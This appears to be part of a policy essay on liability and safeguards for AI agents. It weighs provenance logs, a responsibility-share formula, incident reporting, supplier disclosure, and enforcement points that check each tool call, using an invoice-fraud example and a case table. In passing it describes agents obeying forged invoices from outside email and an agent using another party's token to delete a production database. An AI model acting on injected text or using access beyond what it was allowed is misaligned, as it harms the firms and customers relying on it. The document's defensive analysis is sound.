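Much of the discussion below the essay was about criminal liability. One critic agreed that dog owners should pay when their dog bites someone, but thought it absurd to treat them as if they had bitten the victim themselves. The essay's author replied that an AI is more like an employee than a dog, and that convicted companies usually pay fines. Another critic pointed out that people could protect themselves by setting up a company just to run the AI. The critics are right that compensation is a better basis for such a rule than criminal law.

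Even if the rule covers only compensation, making one party always pay gives the others less reason to be careful. A large model provider could respond by refusing to serve agents that do not report their tools or isolate new ones, and vendors would have to comply. The invoice firm could not put the same pressure on its suppliers. Making the model provider pay would therefore improve safety more than making the firm pay, but it would also give the provider a detailed view of its customers' business.

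### Records that connect actions to parties

Srinivasan wants the law to require a record each time one AI agent passes work to another. The record would state which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify. If harm followed, a court could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent was mainly responsible, unless that developer proved otherwise. Srinivasan offers this presumption as one way to extend California's AB 316 to cases involving several companies, along with joint liability and dividing liability according to fault.

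Companies could use an existing format for these records. The OpenTelemetry project, which develops common standards for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls. But Srinivasan's proposal covers only work that passes between agents, and the converter is an ordinary tool. To help the invoice firm, the duty would have to include tool calls, and even then the record would not show the copy sent to the thieves.

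Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, go further and try to calculate each party's share of responsibility. They define a party's causal contribution as

κ = P(harm | what happened) − P(harm | the same events without that party's relevant choices).

A party's share is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it could not. Foreseeability depends on what a well-informed party in that role should have expected, so a company cannot reduce its share by avoiding information. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, such as standards bodies and regulators.

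Suppose the invoice fraud had a 50% chance of happening as events unfolded. Without the author's copying, the chance would have been 10%, so the author's κ is 0.4. The vendor's κ is also 0.4 if blocking the converter's internet connection would have lowered the chance to 10%. The firm's κ is 0.2 if requiring an employee's approval would have lowered the chance to 30%, since a busy clerk might have approved some forgeries. If all three could have foreseen the fraud and institutions bear no share, the author bears 40%, the vendor 40% and the firm 20%.

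These figures are invented, and a court would struggle to find better ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe κ directly, and suggest estimating it by replaying recorded events with one element changed. The formula also does not determine the institutions' share, which is whatever the others do not bear. If a court gave institutions 25%, the three other parties would bear 30%, 30% and 15%, which would satisfy the formula just as well.

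Hu and colleagues also trained monitors to estimate from the beginning of an agent's run whether it will fail. On four collections of test tasks, the monitors did much better than chance. In web-browsing tasks, for example, a badly chosen search query about a quarter of the way through signalled a 51% risk of failure. Hu and colleagues trace this warning sign to the developer of the search skill, who had not specified what it should retrieve. A monitor's prediction could help a firm stop an agent in time, but it would be weak evidence in a lawsuit because it does not show who caused the failure.

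Detailed records cost money, and large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. Hu and colleagues reply that a lack of trust slows the adoption of agents more than the cost of records does. That may be true of banks and hospitals, but OpenClaw's popularity suggests that many users will adopt an agent without such records.

Privacy is a harder problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop where 30 experts found that records meant to hold companies to account can become a form of surveillance. If the invoice agent's log kept every document, it would contain a second copy of the bank details that the thieves wanted. Jenkins and colleagues suggest several layers of records, with different access rules and deletion dates. For instance, the ordinary log could contain only a digital fingerprint of each form,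 while the firm kept the form itself in its accounts. Jenkins and colleagues also warn that the records needed to investigate a failure may belong to another company, so a duty to keep them should include a duty to hand them over.

### Central reporting and disclosure by suppliers

No company in the chain can see whether the same tool has harmed other companies' customers. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body gather the information that companies already provide under the EU AI Act. If five firms lost money while using the same converter, each might blame its own staff, but an official with all five reports could see the connection.

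The AI Office may not have enough staff to compare incident reports. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had 125 employees in late 2025, in six units with many other tasks. METR, a private organisation that tests advanced models, had 30 employees working almost entirely on the risks of agents. The AI Office paid its senior technical staff USD 52,000 to 109,000, while METR offered USD 200,000 to 340,000. Staffing is a greater concern for testing models than for comparing reports, because a small team with good software could search for tool names that appear in several incidents.

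The larger difficulty is that the AI Act does not require anyone to report most incidents, because agents like the invoice agent are not high-risk. A central body would learn more if it also received the vulnerability reports that vendors must file under the Cyber Resilience Act. It could then warn the registries and vendors that supply the affected tool.

Public information about agents could also help buyers. Gardhouse and colleagues point to the 2025 AI Agent Index, which documents technical and safety features of 30 agents in use. But an index of products cannot record what a particular firm has connected to its agent, which keys are on the firm's computers or how the agent's tools have changed since the firm bought it.

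Suppliers would have to disclose some of what an agent can reach through their tools. Tool authors could fill in a standard form stating where the tool runs, what data it reads, where it sends that data, which actions are irreversible and what changed in the latest version. An AI bill of materials could include the same fields. Commercial suppliers might accept this if enough customers asked. According to Reed and colleagues, the UK's financial regulator requires firms to ensure that outside technology suppliers report developments that could seriously affect their work. Suppliers then began to offer special terms for financial customers. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators could also publish a list of what AI users should ask for, which would not bind suppliers but would make it harder for them to refuse.

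A thief would lie on the form, but for a tool on the firm's own machine, the host could treat the answers as limits and block any connection the author had not declared. A new version that declared an internet connection would then alert the firm. The host cannot enforce such limits on remote tools, so for those the form would mainly help honest suppliers share what they know, as Railway could have done about its tokens.

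### Adjusting ordinary liability law

Herbosch thinks existing law needs only targeted changes. Herbosch also thinks developers should generally pay for harm their agents cause, regardless of fault, unless a deployer made a free and informed choice to take the risk or the agent brings large benefits to society as a whole. In the second case, Herbosch would spread the losses more widely, for example through compulsory insurance.

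Deployers would still be liable only for negligence, but the law would expect more care from those who knew more. The firm would have a weak claim for its EUR 60,000 if the invoice vendor had clearly explained that the converter could reach the internet and that the agent could pay strangers, and a stronger claim if the vendor had mentioned this only in a long manual. The customers made no choice, so the exception for informed choices should not reduce their claims. Courts could ask what a deployer should have understood, to keep it from ignoring what its vendor sends.

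Herbosch also wants either diligent developers and deployers to keep logs or the burden of proof to shift to them. Ramakrishnan shows that American courts already have ways to help claimants prove causation. For example, when a company fails to give a warning, many courts presume that the victim would have followed it. A similar presumption could help the invoice firm's customers show that a missing inventory led to their loss.

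Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence when a model clearly malfunctions, and extend negligence to financial losses when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. An agent that uses someone else's key to delete a database might qualify, which would help companies like PocketOS. Paying a forged invoice probably would not, because the agent was deceived and did nothing like a crime.

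Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks. Testing a product creates documents that a claimant can use to show that the product was dangerous and that the developer knew. The documents may also show that the developer was careful, but a company could decide that it is safer not to test. Ramakrishnan considers this especially serious for advanced AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover its dangers.

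A participant in the forum discussion proposed strict liability, under which claimants would not need evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan replies that claimants must still prove that the product caused the harm, which tests can help them do, and that evidence that a company knew of a danger can still lead to punitive damages. Strict liability would therefore solve only part of the problem. Lawmakers could impose extra damages on developers that failed to look for harm or hire independent investigators, but Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough and concludes that the law must require investigation in advance.

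The warning is less convincing for a vendor that checks ordinary tools. The vendor of the invoice agent could quickly compare two versions of the converter and, if it found hidden copying, remove the tool the same day, which would be good evidence of care. A company has a stronger incentive not to check when it expects to find something it cannot fix, such as a model's tendency to take keys or obey text from strangers. For those risks, Ramakrishnan's case for required testing is persuasive.

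### Limiting reach instead of only recording it

Knowing what an agent can reach doesn't make the agent safe. Reed and colleagues argue that organisations need more than policies for reviewing an agent's decisions, and should also use technical limits to keep it from doing more than they intended. These include lists of approved tools, credentials that expire quickly and a requirement that a person approve any irreversible action.

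These limits can also make the inventory easier. If the system blocks everything the firm has not approved, the firm only has to list what its agent needs, not every key and connection the agent could use, which it might never fully find. This works only if the system checks every action.

Surapani and colleagues describe a design in which the check takes place at each tool call, outside the model. They follow authority from the person who delegates a task, through the organisation and its agents, to the tool. Separately, they track where the information behind each action came from. With some invented rules for the invoice firm, a payment would work like this:

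1. The finance manager asks the agent to pay the week's bills. No later step may exceed the authority that the manager has delegated.
2. The firm has already set the rules. The agent may pay up to EUR 10,000 at a time, and only to accounts on the supplier list. A program outside the model holds the bank credential, so the agent never sees it.
3. The agent reads an emailed invoice and proposes to pay EUR 10,000 to a new account.
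4. The enforcement point, a program between the agent and its tools, stops the call before it reaches the bank. It compares the proposed payment with the manager's request and the firm's rules.
5. It also checks where the account number came from. The number came from an outside email, which has no authority to add a supplier.
6. The enforcement point refuses the payment or refers it to an employee, who phones the supplier on a number the firm already had.
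7. If the employee approves, the program issues a credential that works for this one payment and expires within minutes. The log records the manager, the agent, the amount, the account, the rules and the source of the account number.

This should stop all six forged invoices at the fifth step, even if the model treats them as genuine. It would not stop the theft of the bank details, because sending a form to the converter is an approved action.

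The firm has to be responsible for the enforcement point because the firm sets the rules and issues the credentials. A company of 200 people could not easily write the enforcement program, so the vendor should supply it and make sure the agent cannot bypass it. The firm could also pay the vendor to run it, but the vendor would then hold bank credentials for all its customers and become an attractive target.

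Having an employee approve a payment is useful only if the employee can judge it. Jenkins and colleagues say that people who supervise agents need the power to intervene, enough information, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A clerk who sees only "Pay supplier: EUR 10,000?" does not have enough information. The request should also show that the account is new and that its number came from an email.

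These limits make agents less convenient to use. An invoice agent can work well with a short list of accounts and tools, but a coding agent often needs to read unfamiliar websites and run new commands. The developer could let it read widely but allow it to change things only in a test environment. The technology is also unfinished. Surapani and colleagues find few documented deployments that can reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep them within what that person delegated and let the person challenge them afterwards.

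### How the proposals would have worked in real cases

The table applies the proposals to the email tool that began copying messages to a hidden recipient, the harmful skills on ClawHub and the PocketOS deletion. Blocking undeclared internet connections might not have stopped the email tool, because it was allowed to send messages, but checking each message's recipients would have caught the hidden one.

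| Proposal | postmark-mcp | Harmful ClawHub skills | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full responsibility for the operator | Little help, because the tool's code copied the emails, not the AI | Little help where a skill's own code stole the data | The company running the model pays under the essay's rule; PocketOS bears its own loss under Burgess's |
| Traceable records | Help find affected users, but show only normal calls to the tool | Show who installed which skill | Show where the agent found the token and how it used it, after the deletion |
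| Central reporting | Could connect complaints from several victims | Could reveal the campaign behind most of the first 341 skills | Could have warned others after Railway's earlier deletion on 13 April, if somebody had reported it |
| Disclosure by suppliers | The author would have lied; the host could enforce a declared list of recipients | The authors would have lied; the host could block undeclared connections for local skills | Railway would have had to disclose the token's full access and the immediate deletion |
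| Changes to liability law | A vendor that supplied the tool would have more reason to test updates | Little help against anonymous authors without money | Could let PocketOS claim its financial loss from a negligent model developer |
| Limits on reach | Fixed versions or a check on recipients could have stopped the copying | An approved list could have kept out skills that nobody had reviewed | A token without the power to delete, or a block on requests to Railway, would have prevented the deletion |
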